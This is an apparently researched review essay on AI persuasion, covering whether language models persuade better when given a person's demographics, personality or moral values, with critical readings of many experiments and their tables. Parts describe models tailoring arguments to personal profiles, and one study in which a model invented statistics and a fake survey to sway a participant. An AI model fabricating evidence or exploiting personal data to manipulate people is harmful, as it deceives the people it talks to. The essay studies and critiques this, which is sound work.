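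The researchers also caution that their debates followed a fixed structure, while arguments on social media are unpredictable. Participants were anonymous to each other and came from a platform that pays people to take part in research. They had no relationship with their opponent and no reason to care about the outcome.

Participants recognized GPT-4 as an AI about three-quarters of the time, but when their opponent was human, their guesses were no better than chance. GPT-4's advantage therefore did not depend on being mistaken for a person, as the Reddit accounts in the Zurich experiment were. Dolan reports that people who believed they were debating an AI shifted their opinions more, perhaps because an AI seems less threatening. But participants guessed after the debate, and changing their minds may have made them more likely to guess AI.

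### What GPT-4 did with the profile

Nobody has established how GPT-4 used the six facts. Salvi and colleagues used software to measure features of the arguments such as pronouns, emotional words, analytical language and reading ease, and a classifier to detect social elements such as knowledge, trust, support and similarity. These features hardly differed between GPT-4's arguments with and without a profile. GPT-4 was more analytical than the human debaters and relied more on factual knowledge, while the humans wrote longer and simpler texts and used "I" and "you" more. Some of this follows from the prompt, which limited GPT-4 to a sentence or two and discouraged it from addressing the opponent.

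Salvi told Dolan that the profile affected GPT-4's choice of arguments but not its style. When defending a universal basic income, it presented the policy to Republicans as a source of economic growth and innovation, and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* describes one such debate, in which GPT-4 appealed to economic growth to argue for a basic income to a middle-aged white Republican man.

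In that debate, GPT-4 couldn't change its side and could make only one or two points, so the profile could help it only by changing which points it made. The man's party, which the prompt had marked as important, is an obvious reason to lead with growth, while his age, sex and race suggest no particular argument about a basic income. Word counts wouldn't detect this choice, because a sentence about growth can be just as analytical and readable as one about inequality. The same was true of the savers and parents in the heat-pump example, where each group had its own best message.

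The example makes Salvi's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. Without a profile, GPT-4 might also have written to the same man about growth, and he might have found an argument about inequality at least as convincing. West also says it is unclear how a model exploits such information, and suggests asking models to explain their choices. But a model's explanation may not match what drove its output, so a better test would be to show each person one of the two arguments at random.

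### Later experiments with richer profiles

Salvi and colleagues thought that more detailed data and better prompts could produce stronger effects than their six facts and simple instruction. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) tested both. In the study, 33 people debated GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, which was given their age, gender, profession, education, main country of residence and scores on a short personality test. Participants argued for their own view on topics about which few people have firm opinions, such as space tourism and drug imports.

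Each participant went through six interactions in random order, four of them debates. In the simple debate, GPT-4o mini was given the person's opinion on the topic but no profile. In the personalized debate, it was also given the profile and told to tailor its arguments. In the statistics debate, it had no profile but could invent realistic figures and sources. The mixed debate combined the profile with invented statistics. In the other two interactions, participants read a single argument by a person or by the model.

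| Interaction | Average shift toward the argued side, 7-point scale | Share who shifted toward it |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, simple | 0.78 | 43% |
| Debate, personalized | 0.48 | 34% |
| Debate, invented statistics | 0.82 | 44% |
| Debate, mixed | 1.15 | 51% |
| Human-written argument | 0.83 | 32% |
| Model-written argument | 0.72 | 46% |

With the profile alone, GPT-4o mini did 0.30 points worse than with the simple prompt. Timm and colleagues noticed that it spent much of each reply empathizing and restating the person's opinion, which left less room for facts. With both the profile and invented statistics, it did 0.32 points better than with invented statistics alone. But each average in the table has a margin of error of about 0.46 points, so both differences could be due to chance.

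One exchange from the mixed condition shows each step from profile to argument. The participant, a teacher with a master's degree, was debating content moderation on social media. From her profile, one copy of the model inferred that she valued diverse perspectives and might fear that censorship would hinder critical thinking. A second copy made up a survey by a "Digital Safety Institute", in which 62 percent of users thought moderation led to healthier discussion. A third wrote the reply she saw, which addressed that possible fear by saying moderation was about making sure all voices could be heard, and cited the 62 percent figure as support.

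The experiment illustrates how tailoring and deception can work together, but it can't show that the combination is what persuades people. Only the mixed condition used three copies of the model that planned in private before replying, and that planning might have helped just as much without a profile or with true statistics. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also couldn't measure whether the effect lasted, because they told participants after the study that the facts were probably false.

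*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) used a larger sample and a fuller profile. Along with demographics, its GPT-4o chatbot received a one-sentence self-description, measures of openness to change and need for closure, answers to survey questions on related issues, and the person's opening rating and written argument on the debate topic. The debates lasted at least ten minutes. Opinions changed by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale when the chatbot had the profile, 0.87 when it didn't, and 0.75 in a control group that read a single opposing statement.

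Jiang and colleagues say that personalization amplified the shifts, but their numbers don't support this for people's opinions. The two chatbot groups, of 82 and 84 people, differed by only 0.06 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.3 to +0.4. The measure is also a poor guide to persuasion because it counts the size of a change but not its direction, so someone whose view hardened by a point counts the same as someone who moved a point toward the chatbot's side.

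GPT-4o was supposed to hold the opposing view, but it moved further toward the humans' position than they moved toward its own. The researchers had it rate its position after each conversation, and the rating had shifted by 1.48 points with a profile and 1.19 without. The difference between those figures could be chance, but it suggests that a profile could backfire if a model trained to be agreeable uses what it knows about someone to accommodate them instead of trying to change their mind.

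*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) challenges Salvi's result most directly. Dalmiere and colleagues took ten of their topics from Salvi's experiment, choosing those on which opinions had changed most. Participants read a text on each topic. For 164 people, GPT-4 had written the texts using their demographics, their politics and a value they had described as important to them. Another 156 read neutral texts. The average change was 0.055 with GPT-4's texts and 0.056 with the neutral ones, and Dalmiere and colleagues write that they cannot reproduce Salvi's result.

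Dalmiere and colleagues did not test a human persuader or GPT-4 without a profile, so their study cannot show whether the profile made GPT-4 more persuasive. They also mistook the 81.2 percent figure for the gain from personalization, and used it to decide how many participants they needed. Timm and colleagues make the same mistake in describing models as about 80 percent more persuasive when given demographic information. Dalmiere and colleagues scored change as the later rating minus the earlier one. If some texts argued for a proposition and others against it, successful persuasion in opposite directions would cancel out.

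The format may also matter, because these participants read texts and could not argue back. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found interactive setups more persuasive than single messages after accounting for other differences between studies, although it included few studies. It found no consistent difference between models and humans, which fits the weak result for GPT-4 without a profile.

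None of the three later experiments repeated Salvi's design, and all of them used OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier. They were too small to detect a modest gain in persuasion from giving the model a profile. Detecting a gain of that size took a trial with about 77,000 participants.

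## Are written messages matched to a person's traits more persuasive?

A profile of the reader should be more useful for writing an ad or a fundraising post than in a conversation, where it may add little to what a persuader learns from people's replies. Experiments have found that people often prefer messages matched to their traits, but most of them compared these messages with ones aimed at the opposite type of person. Tailoring helped in about half of the tests that used a generic message for comparison instead.

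### From a trait score to an ad

Psychologists commonly describe personality by five traits, called the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait is a scale, so an introvert is someone who scores low on extraversion.

A language model can turn a trait score into a tailored message with a simple prompt. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ranked people on three traits and picked the one on which each person was furthest from the middle. Someone at the 40th percentile for openness, the 70th for extraversion and the 15th for conscientiousness counted as low in conscientiousness. They then asked ChatGPT for a short ad for a weekend in Rome, tailored to someone low in that trait, and told it not to mention personality. One ad included the line "who cares about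 schedules and plans?"

Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, described traits in their prompts instead of naming them. They asked GPT-4 to advertise a smartwatch in Chinese to people who were "open to new experiences and artistic", and separately to people who were "down-to-earth and traditional". In translation, the ad for high scorers on openness called the watch "a creative extension of your individuality", while the ad for low scorers offered "one-tap access to health data, calls, and payments".

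Both teams matched each message to one trait at a time. Matz and her coauthors had planned to use whole profiles, but ChatGPT tended to write one sentence for each trait instead of an ad for someone with all of them.

### Seven experiments with GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Sandra Matz, who led the 2017 Facebook experiments, and her colleagues ran seven sub-studies with a total of 1,788 people. They used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old.

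| Sub-study | People | Messages | Compared with | Matching effect | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 120 | iPhone ads | Ad for the opposite trait | Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion | Agreeableness |
| 1b | 471 | Same ads | Ad for the opposite trait | Same three traits | Agreeableness |
| 2 | 192 | Sneaker ads, exercise messages, climate appeals | Messages for other traits or values | Openness, extraversion, three of five moral values | Conscientiousness, agreeableness, focus on gains or on avoiding losses, two moral values |
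| 3a | 192 | iPhone ads, one at a time | Ads for other traits | Ratings for openness and extraversion; price offered for extraversion | Price offered for openness |
| 3b | 196 | Climate speeches, one at a time | Speeches for the other political side | Ratings and donations | None |
| 3c | 320 | One iPhone ad and one climate speech each | Opposite message, shown to other people | Ratings of both | Money offered for both |
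| 4 | 297 | Ads for a trip to Rome and for sneakers | Generic ad | Ratings and price offered for Rome | Ratings and price offered for sneakers |

In the first two sub-studies, people saw two iPhone ads side by side, one written for each end of a trait, and rated which was more effective on an 11-point scale. In the larger one, for each standard deviation people were higher in extraversion, their preference for the extravert ad was 0.29 standard deviations stronger. The figure was 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.16 for openness and zero for agreeableness. The team left out neuroticism because an ad written for calm people would probably appeal to anxious people too.

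These figures show that extraverts and introverts judge the two ads differently. But the figures could look the same if everyone preferred the extravert ad and extraverts preferred it more strongly. In that case, tailoring would add nothing.

Some of the preference may also come from people disliking the mismatched ad, as Matz and colleagues acknowledge. If ads written by language models follow the pattern in the earlier meta-analysis of motivational matching, a matched ad's gain over a generic one would be a little more than half of what the first six sub-studies suggest.

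The effects on money were less consistent. In sub-study 3a, people saw four iPhone ads and said after each one how much they would pay for the phone, up to $1,000. People who were one standard deviation more extraverted offered about $33 more after the extravert ad, adjusting for their offers after the other ads. For the climate speeches, an extra standard deviation of liberalism shifted about $2 of a possible $100 toward politicians who made liberal-sounding arguments.

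Sub-study 3c was a stricter test because each person saw only one version of each message and could not compare versions. People still rated matched messages higher, by 0.25 standard deviations for the phone and 0.23 for the speeches. But the effects on money fell to 0.04 and 0.08, neither distinguishable from zero.

Sub-study 1b also tested whether the matching effect persists when people are told about the AI's role. One group learned that an AI had written the ads, another learned that it had also tailored them to different personalities, and a third learned neither. The matching effects did not differ significantly between the groups, but this is weak evidence that disclosure makes no difference. With about 157 people per group, the experiment would usually have missed even a halving of the effect. Participants also had no reason to feel targeted, since they saw both versions of every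 ad and filled in the personality questionnaire afterwards. In the heart-rate experiment, by contrast, people rated the chatbot much less persuasive after learning that it was monitoring their own bodies.

Only the last sub-study measured the gain from personalization. The researchers invited back people whose personality they had measured six to nine months earlier and had ChatGPT write two ads for each person, one for a trip to Rome and one for sneakers. Everyone also saw one of five generic ads for each product. Among people's first ratings, the personalized Rome ad scored 0.43 points higher than the generic ads on a seven-point scale, about 0.3 standard deviations, and people would pay $117 more for the trip, with a very wide interval of about $5 to $230. When the researchers compared each person's responses to both Rome ads, the advantages were only 0.24 points and $58. The personalized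 sneaker ad did slightly better on every measure, but none of the differences were statistically significant.

Matz and her coauthors suggest that a trip gives an ad more to personalize than a shoe does, or that people respond more to matching when a purchase is expensive. But the Rome prompt also named the trait, while the sneaker prompt used descriptions such as "disorganized and careless", and the Rome ads always came first. We therefore can't tell from the experiment which of these differences mattered.

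Even the Rome result may not be entirely due to matching. In the paper's examples, the generic ad has about 70 words, while the three personalized ads have about 95 to 120 and suggest more specific things to do. Asking ChatGPT to write for a particular kind of person may just produce a livelier ad. The study could have tested this by showing some people an ad written for a different personality.

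The paper's abstract reports that personalized messages were more influential than "non-personalized messages", a description that fits only this last sub-study. Others have repeated this description. Xu and colleagues, for example, write that the personalized messages consistently beat generic ones.

### Political ads matched to openness

Much of the public concern about personality targeting goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that boasted of swaying voters by exploiting their psychological weaknesses and closed in 2018. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) tested a version of this targeting on British participants, using openness as the only personality trait.

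Their first two studies, with 440 and 804 people, used ten real political ads from Facebook. A language model estimated how much each ad's text would attract people high in openness. Participants rated how persuasive they found each ad, from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the mismatch between every person and every ad:

mismatch = |person's openness − ad's openness|, with both measured in standard deviations.

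Each extra unit of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 points in the first study and 0.08 in the second.

The next two studies, with about 800 people each, used GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite ads in a high-openness and a low-openness version. Participants saw a randomly chosen version of each ad. Each unit of mismatch lowered ratings by 0.01 points for GPT-3, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and by 0.03 points for ChatGPT (95 percent interval 0.02 to 0.04). GPT-3 may have done worse because it barely changed the ads. Across all the ads, its two versions differed by only 0.07 standard deviations in estimated openness, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT. The experiment used the ten pairs from each model that differed most, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

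None of the four studies included a generic ad. The nearest equivalent is an ad of average openness, which would suit people near the mean and be moderately mismatched to everyone else. People are, on average, about 0.8 standard deviations from the mean, so on ChatGPT's figures a perfectly matched ad would beat the average one by roughly 0.8 × 0.03, or 0.02 points on the five-point scale.

Simchon and colleagues accept that the effects are small but argue that they add up at scale. They estimate that matched ads would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000 than ads with a typical mismatch, counting people as persuaded if their rating of the ad rises above the midpoint of the scale. This estimate seems to reflect the human-written ads. If ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about one point, ChatGPT's coefficient would give no more than about 1,100 extra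 people.

Nobody in these studies reported a change in their political views or their vote. The researchers defend using ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which rated persuasiveness correlated with attitudes or intentions at r = .41. Jones and Bergen describe the link between perceived and actual effectiveness as relatively weak. Both statements can be true because a correlation of .41 leaves about five-sixths of the variation unexplained. People can think an ad is well suited to someone like them without changing their views.

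### Donation appeals with true and false profiles

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) avoided several of these problems by comparing personalized messages with both generic and mismatched ones, and by letting participants give away real money. The profiles were mainly demographic, covering age group, gender, left or right politics, and whether the person was religious.

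The two experiments had 658 and 642 American participants. Each person saw six short social media posts for cancer research charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people. In each set of three, one post was generic, one matched the reader's profile, and one matched the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see one post aimed at young, nonreligious, left-leaning women. Participants then divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities, could like or dislike each post, and rated how persuasive it was.

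In the first experiment, personalized posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, they did:

| Outcome in the second experiment | Personalized | Generic | Falsely personalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus given, all posts | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Rated persuasiveness, GPT-4.5 posts (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Rated persuasiveness, human posts (1 to 7) | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |
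| Average reaction, GPT-4.5 posts (−1 to 1) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The gain of 2.6 percentage points over generic posts is about a quarter of a cent. It is statistically significant for all posts together, but not quite for GPT-4.5's posts alone (P = 0.059). Because the posts competed for one small bonus on a single page, the experiment shows how tailoring moved money between charities, but not whether people would give more in total if every charity tailored its appeals.

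Caffier and colleagues attribute the better result in the second experiment to the human writers. In the first experiment, students and graduates with training in behavioral science wrote for many kinds of people. In the second, ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves and competed for a bonus. That could explain an improvement in the human posts, but GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments. Their advantage over generic posts was far from significant in the first experiment and nearly significant in the second, so chance is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference.

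False profiles had a more consistent negative effect, though mainly on readers' ratings of GPT-4.5's posts. In both experiments, readers liked its falsely personalized posts less than its generic ones and rated them less persuasive, by 0.34 standard deviations in the first experiment. Ratings of the human posts showed no such drop. GPT-4.5 may have relied more on the profile than the human writers did, which would make the mismatches more obvious.

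These results give a rough estimate of the break-even accuracy from the earlier section, l / (g + l), where g is the gain from a correct profile and l is the loss from a wrong one. For donations in the second experiment, g was 2.6 points and l was 0.1, so tailoring would increase donations on average if the profile were right more than about 4 percent of the time. But for the same participants' ratings of GPT-4.5's posts, g was about zero and l was 0.39, so tailoring would not improve ratings at any accuracy.

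A charity cares about donations, but the experiment measured imprecisely how much a false profile reduces them. The true l for donations could be nearly 2 points, which would raise the break-even accuracy to about 40 percent. But the false profiles got nearly everything wrong, and a real system that mistook a reader's age but correctly guessed her politics and religion would probably lose less. Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers to send generic appeals when they doubt their data, which is sensible because GPT-4.5's generic posts did only slightly worse than its personalized ones in all of these comparisons.

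Posts by GPT-4.5 also raised more than posts by human writers. In the first experiment they raised 14.2 percent of the bonus per post, compared with 12.7 percent for the human writers, and in the second they raised 13.3 percent, compared with 10.5 percent. In the second experiment, a charity would have gained about as much from having GPT-4.5 write its post instead of a person as from tailoring the post to the reader.

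### Phone ads by trait and by general principle

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, studied personality matching and general persuasion techniques separately. In their first study, 400 Americans each rated one of four one-line ads for a fictional phone. GPT-3.5 wrote two of the ads, one for people high in openness and one for people high in neuroticism, and humans wrote the other two for the same groups.

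People high in openness rated the product in GPT-3.5's openness ad at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 among other people. They were also more willing to buy it and to look for more information. The neuroticism ad showed no benefit. People high in neuroticism were less willing to buy than others (3.77 against 4.15), though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that anxious people want reassurance, and that an ad that reflects their worries makes them more cautious.

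The openness result compares different people who saw the same ad, so it doesn't show that a matched ad works better than a generic or mismatched one. People who enjoy novelty may be keener on new phones. If so, they would have rated any ad for a new phone higher. The paper's discussion section describes the AI ads as more effective than generic ones for this group, but the study had no generic ads.

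Among people who matched the target trait, GPT-3.5's ads and the human ads received similar ratings. When all participants chose among the four ads side by side, the two AI ads got 51.1 percent of the choices, about the same share as the two human ads. The most popular ad was the human-written one targeting openness, with 31.8 percent, even though the participants had a range of personalities.

The second study used ads that were not personalized. Eight hundred people each chose between a human-made ad and an AI-made ad, both with images and based on the same general principle. They chose the AI ad 59.1 percent of the time overall.

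| Principle | Share choosing the AI ad | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (expert endorsement) | 63.0% | 0.52 |
| Consensus (popularity with other users) | 62.5% | 0.50 |
| Cognition (rational argument about features) | 59.5% | 0.38 |
| Scarcity (limited availability) | 51.5% | 0.06 |

These percentages are based on only four pairs of ads, so one very good or bad ad could have changed them a lot. One of the researchers, who had no advertising training, chose each AI ad from the output of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4.

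Meguellati and colleagues present the two studies as a progression from matching human-written ads at personalization to beating them at persuasion. But the second study used newer models, added images, measured a different outcome and personalized none of its ads, so it can't show whether general principles of persuasion work better than tailoring. It does suggest that a model can write a very good generic ad, which raises the standard that a tailored ad has to beat.

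### When everyone prefers the same version

The smartwatch ads from the start of this section show that an ad can match a person's style well and still be a worse ad. In their first experiment, Xu and colleagues showed 189 people in China pairs of messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination, tailored to high or low openness or conscientiousness. Matching had a clear effect in only one of the four combinations. People high in conscientiousness leaned more toward the vaccine message written for them than other people did, by 0.64 to 0.72 standard deviations.

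In the other combinations, people of both types tended to favor the same version. On average, participants preferred the practical smartwatch ad to the artistic one, and the low-openness vaccine message by a wide margin (0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations). This resembles the lower case in the heat-pump table, where one message was best for everybody. An advertiser would probably have done better sending artistic people the practical ad than the artistic one.

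The researchers attributed this result to GPT-4 changing the substance of the messages along with their style. When it wrote for artistic readers, it said little about health tracking or payments, which are the reasons most people buy a smartwatch. In a second experiment, they listed the product's core features in the prompt and let the model vary only how it presented them. Matched messages were then more persuasive for several traits and topics.

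A third experiment tested other products and causes, and some framings suited a topic regardless of the reader. People generally preferred an extraverted message for a music festival and an agreeable one for a donation. The iPhone and sneaker results that came from comparing high and low scorers could hide a similar shared preference. Xu and colleagues' fix makes matching easier to detect, but they did not include a generic message either, so it does not establish that matching works better than a good ad written for everyone.

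### The argument about when tailoring works

In a 2024 letter, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who worked together on the ChatGPT experiments, argued that researchers should ask when personalization works instead of whether it does. They were responding to an experiment that had found no gain from tailoring political messages to demographics. According to *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), they attributed that result to the model barely personalizing the messages and working from simple demographics instead of "rich psychological characteristics".

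In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), Teeny gives the example of an advertiser who might show a science-fiction fan a commercial for a fantasy film because the genres seem similar, without knowing that this fan can't stand dragons and elves. The idea behind the example is plausible because people care about some of their attributes more than others. The pensioner in the heat-pump example may worry about his income every day but rarely think of himself as a man in his seventies. A message about his budget could persuade him even if an equally accurate one about his age group had no effect.

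Some of the results fit this argument. The choice of trait seems to matter, since matching effects appeared fairly often for openness and extraversion but not for agreeableness or neuroticism. But none of these experiments measured how much participants cared about the trait. After seeing their results, Matz and her coauthors proposed other explanations for the pattern, such as that the model's training data contained more text about openness and extraversion, or that agreeable people respond well to any kind of persuasion.

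The evidence that psychological profiles work better than demographic ones is thin. Personality-based ads beat generic ads for the trip to Rome but not clearly for the sneakers. Demographic appeals beat generic appeals in the second donation experiment but not in the first. Each type of profile therefore has one success and one unclear result, measured on different outcomes. Given these mixed results, Kellogg Insight's summary of the research, that individualized messages do better than generic ones, is also too confident.

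Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their messages were only slightly personalized and that richer data might help. They reject the idea that personalizing by demographics was bound to fail, since party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes. Campaigns can also obtain this information much more easily than personality scores. They add that their experiment measured changes in attitude, which several of the studies cited against them did not. This last point seems right to me, because ratings of an ad are weak grounds for dismissing a null result on what people believe.

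It is still worth asking when tailoring works, but researchers need to make their predictions in advance. Otherwise, they can blame any failure on the wrong attribute or the wrong prompt. Teeny and Matz (2026), in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, propose classifying studies by the source and type of personal data, the complexity of the tailoring, and how the message reaches people. That would help researchers see which combinations nobody has tried, but it wouldn't predict which of them will work.

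To test this directly, researchers could ask people which of their attributes matter to them on a given issue, then randomly assign each person a message tailored to an important attribute, a message tailored to an unimportant one, or the best available generic message. If Teeny and Matz are right, only the first should clearly beat the generic message. Moral values would be a good attribute to start with, because people tend to care more about them than about where they fall on a personality scale.

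## Does it help when a model argues from the audience's moral values?

Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to moral values the audience already holds. Psychologists have often found that it persuades better than appeals to values the audience cares less about. But in the largest test with language models, telling a model to reframe made it slightly less persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

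The technique draws on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five groups: care (protecting others from harm), fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which includes sanctity and disgust. In surveys, liberals endorse care and fairness (the "individualizing" foundations) more strongly than conservatives do, while conservatives put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity (the "binding" foundations). These are average differences, so a person's party is only a rough guide to their values.

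To reframe an argument, a persuader works out which values matter most to the audience, looks for a true connection between the policy and one of those values, and rebuilds the argument around it. For a reader who puts care and fairness first, the argument for the heat-pump subsidy could be that poorer families can't pay the upfront cost, so without a subsidy only richer households get the lower running costs. For a reader who puts loyalty first, the argument could be that heat pumps run on electricity the country generates itself, so households stop sending money to foreign gas producers.

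The connection has to be true for the argument to be honest. In a country that burns its own gas and imports its electricity, the loyalty argument would be false, and the persuader would have to find another connection or appeal to a different value.

### The experiments behind the idea

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, whose work made the technique well known, first tested whether people reframe without being told to. They asked 93 liberals who supported same-sex marriage to write an argument that would convince conservatives, and offered a chance at a $50 bonus for persuasive ones. Of the arguments, 74 percent appealed to liberal values such as equal rights, and only 9 percent to conservative ones. About a third contradicted conservative values, for example by saying that religion should play no part in the law. In *Moral reframing*, Feinberg and Willer (2019) call the underlying failure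 of understanding a "moral empathy gap".

Stanford News (2015) reports that conservatives found a passage supporting same-sex marriage more persuasive when it appealed to their own values, by presenting same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans, than when it argued from fairness and equality. The researchers found the same pattern when they argued to conservatives for national health insurance, and to liberals for high military spending and for making English the official language.

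Like many of the personality studies, these experiments compared matched messages with mismatched ones. An earlier experiment by Feinberg and Willer (2013) also had a control group. Conservatives supported environmental laws more after reading a message about purity than after reading one about harm or the control text. This result makes it less likely that the whole effect comes from mismatched messages putting people off, but the control text was not a generic argument for the laws.

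Later results have been mostly positive. In two experiments with 4,138 people in total, Mernyk, Voelkel and Willer (2022) found that a presidential candidate gained support by presenting a progressive economic platform in terms of values that appeal beyond the progressive base (*Moral Reframing Increases Support for Economically Progressive Candidates*). But in 2014, Day and colleagues found that matching arguments to people's politics worked inconsistently, and only among conservatives. Their arguments were one sentence long, which may have been too short to make a difference.

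*The Argument and Some Objections*, a course page on moral psychology, raises the question of why reframing seems to work if the theory behind it is flawed and the evidence that cultures differ in their moral psychology is weak. One possible answer is that the reframed argument is new to the audience. A conservative who has heard the equality argument for same-sex marriage many times may never have heard the patriotic one. If so, part of the benefit comes from giving people a new reason, and the benefit depends less on their moral profile than the theory implies.

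### When a model writes the argument

*The Moral Debater* (2022) describes an early system that generated arguments stressing binding values, arguments stressing individualizing values, and arguments whose moral content it did not control. Liberals and conservatives then ranked them. Conservatives put a morally framed argument first 75 percent of the time, and liberals 63 percent. If each set contained one argument of each of the three types, random ranking would do so 67 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence for moral framing in general. Conservatives also ranked the individualizing arguments highest, though a simple match between politics and values would predict that they would prefer the binding ones.

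In work that Noels and colleagues review, El Baff and coauthors had language models rewrite ineffective arguments to suit liberal or conservative readers, and people rated the new versions as significantly more effective. But a competent rewrite should improve a weak argument for any reader, so this result doesn't show whether tailoring the arguments to readers' politics helped.

*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of a model that knows people's values. The researchers randomly assigned 2,877 American adults to a conversation with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to no conversation. Everyone first completed a moral foundations questionnaire, rating, for example, how much they agreed that children need to learn respect for authority. The researchers gave GPT-4o each person's results and told it to draw out the person's views, validate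 their values and argue for transgender rights in terms of those values. Each conversation had about six exchanges.

Immediately after talking to GPT-4o, people felt about 4 to 5 points warmer toward transgender people on a 100-point scale than the control group did. Their support for transgender rights was 0.09 to 0.13 standard deviations higher, and their intentions to act, for instance by signing a petition, were 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations higher. A week later, the effects were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. Dropout is also a concern, because 12.2 percent of the chatbot group left before the first outcome questions, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group. Under worst-case assumptions about who left, only the immediate effect on intentions stays above zero.

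The experiment shows that a conversation of this kind can persuade, but not that the moral matching helped, because no group had a generic conversation with GPT-4o. Crabtree and colleagues tried to address this by having a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score which values each conversation stressed. Fairness scored highest in about nine in ten conversations, whatever the person's priorities. GPT-4o used both of a person's top two values in 36 percent of conversations, one of them in 48 percent and neither in 16 percent.

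GPT-4o adapted its arguments slightly to people's moral values. The weight it put on loyalty, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.06 higher for people with the highest possible loyalty score than for those with the lowest. Closer matches were also associated with larger gains in warmth, about 2 points for every 10 points on a 100-point measure of the match. The researchers adjusted for people's values, ideology and engagement in the conversation, but they could not randomly assign how close the match was, so other differences between people or conversations may explain the link.

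### A loss of 0.78 points in the UK trial

The best comparison of moral reframing with a generic instruction comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In this trial, about 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models, and each conversation used one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic instruction, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, moved people 8.34 points toward the model's side on a 100-point scale. The moral reframing instruction moved them 0.78 points less (95 percent interval roughly 0.33 to 1.23), a reduction of about 9 percent. An instruction to lead with facts and evidence moved them 2.29 points more than the basic one.

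The models still persuaded people when they reframed, by between 7 and 8 points. They would just have done better without the instruction.

One explanation for the loss in persuasion is that moral language displaces facts. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that, across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Multiplying 0.30 by the drop in claims gives a rough estimate of how much of the loss the missing claims could explain.

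| Part of the trial | Claims, basic instruction | Claims, moral reframing | Loss expected from fewer claims | Observed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first conversation | 2.38 | 1.62 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Study 1, second conversation | 1.56 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Study 2 | 3.41 | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Study 3 | 4.33 | 2.09 | 0.67 | 1.82 |

Only the loss in study 3 is statistically significant by itself. The expected loss, averaged the same way as the overall result, is about 0.34 points, a little under half of the 0.78. This estimate may be too high, because instructions that produce more claims also differ in other ways. In study 3, models told to emphasize social norms made about 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as with the basic instruction, but were 0.91 points less persuasive.

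Losing facts may also matter less when the goal is action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had models ask people in Britain to sign real petitions. Telling the models to provide information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mix of all the strategies. None of the eight was moral reframing, which might do better at getting signatures than at changing minds. Crabtree found a larger effect on intentions than on attitudes, which fits this idea, but saying you would sign a petition is much easier than signing one.

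Another explanation is that models reframe crudely. GPT-4o's reliance on fairness in the transgender-rights conversations supports this, since people who care most about loyalty or purity would often have heard arguments that didn't match their values. If the problem were a general lack of ability, though, the loss should shrink with better models. It was largest in study 3, which used only GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, some of the strongest models of early 2025, but these models also made more claims under the basic instruction, which left more room for a loss. Current models are much more capable and may match arguments to values better, but they could still default to fairness if that habit comes from how developers train models to behave.

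The third explanation is that the models had to find out people's values during the conversation, because the trial did not measure moral foundations. The models were instructed to start by exploring the person's values, listen for words that suggest a particular foundation, and frame the issue accordingly. Conversations averaged seven turns, so a couple of opening questions took up a good part of the time for arguing. Some models also received the person's politics and reasons for their initial view, but these are only indirect evidence of moral values.

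Like moral reframing, the instruction to use deep canvassing, a technique in which the persuader listens at length before arguing, had the model open with questions. It did worst of all, 1.53 points below the basic instruction. These were the only two instructions that did significantly worse than the basic one overall. Both also produced few claims, so the trial can't separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of leaving out facts. Together, the time spent on questions and the facts left out as a result seem to explain the poor results better than clumsy reframing alone.

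The trial also included many people who already leaned toward the model's side, while Feinberg and Willer designed reframing to win over opponents. A fairer test would recruit opponents, measure their values beforehand, and randomly give the model those values, another person's values or none. It would also keep the number of facts equal across groups, to show whether the moral match itself helps. Crabtree's experiment measured values and the UK trial included a generic comparison, but neither did both.

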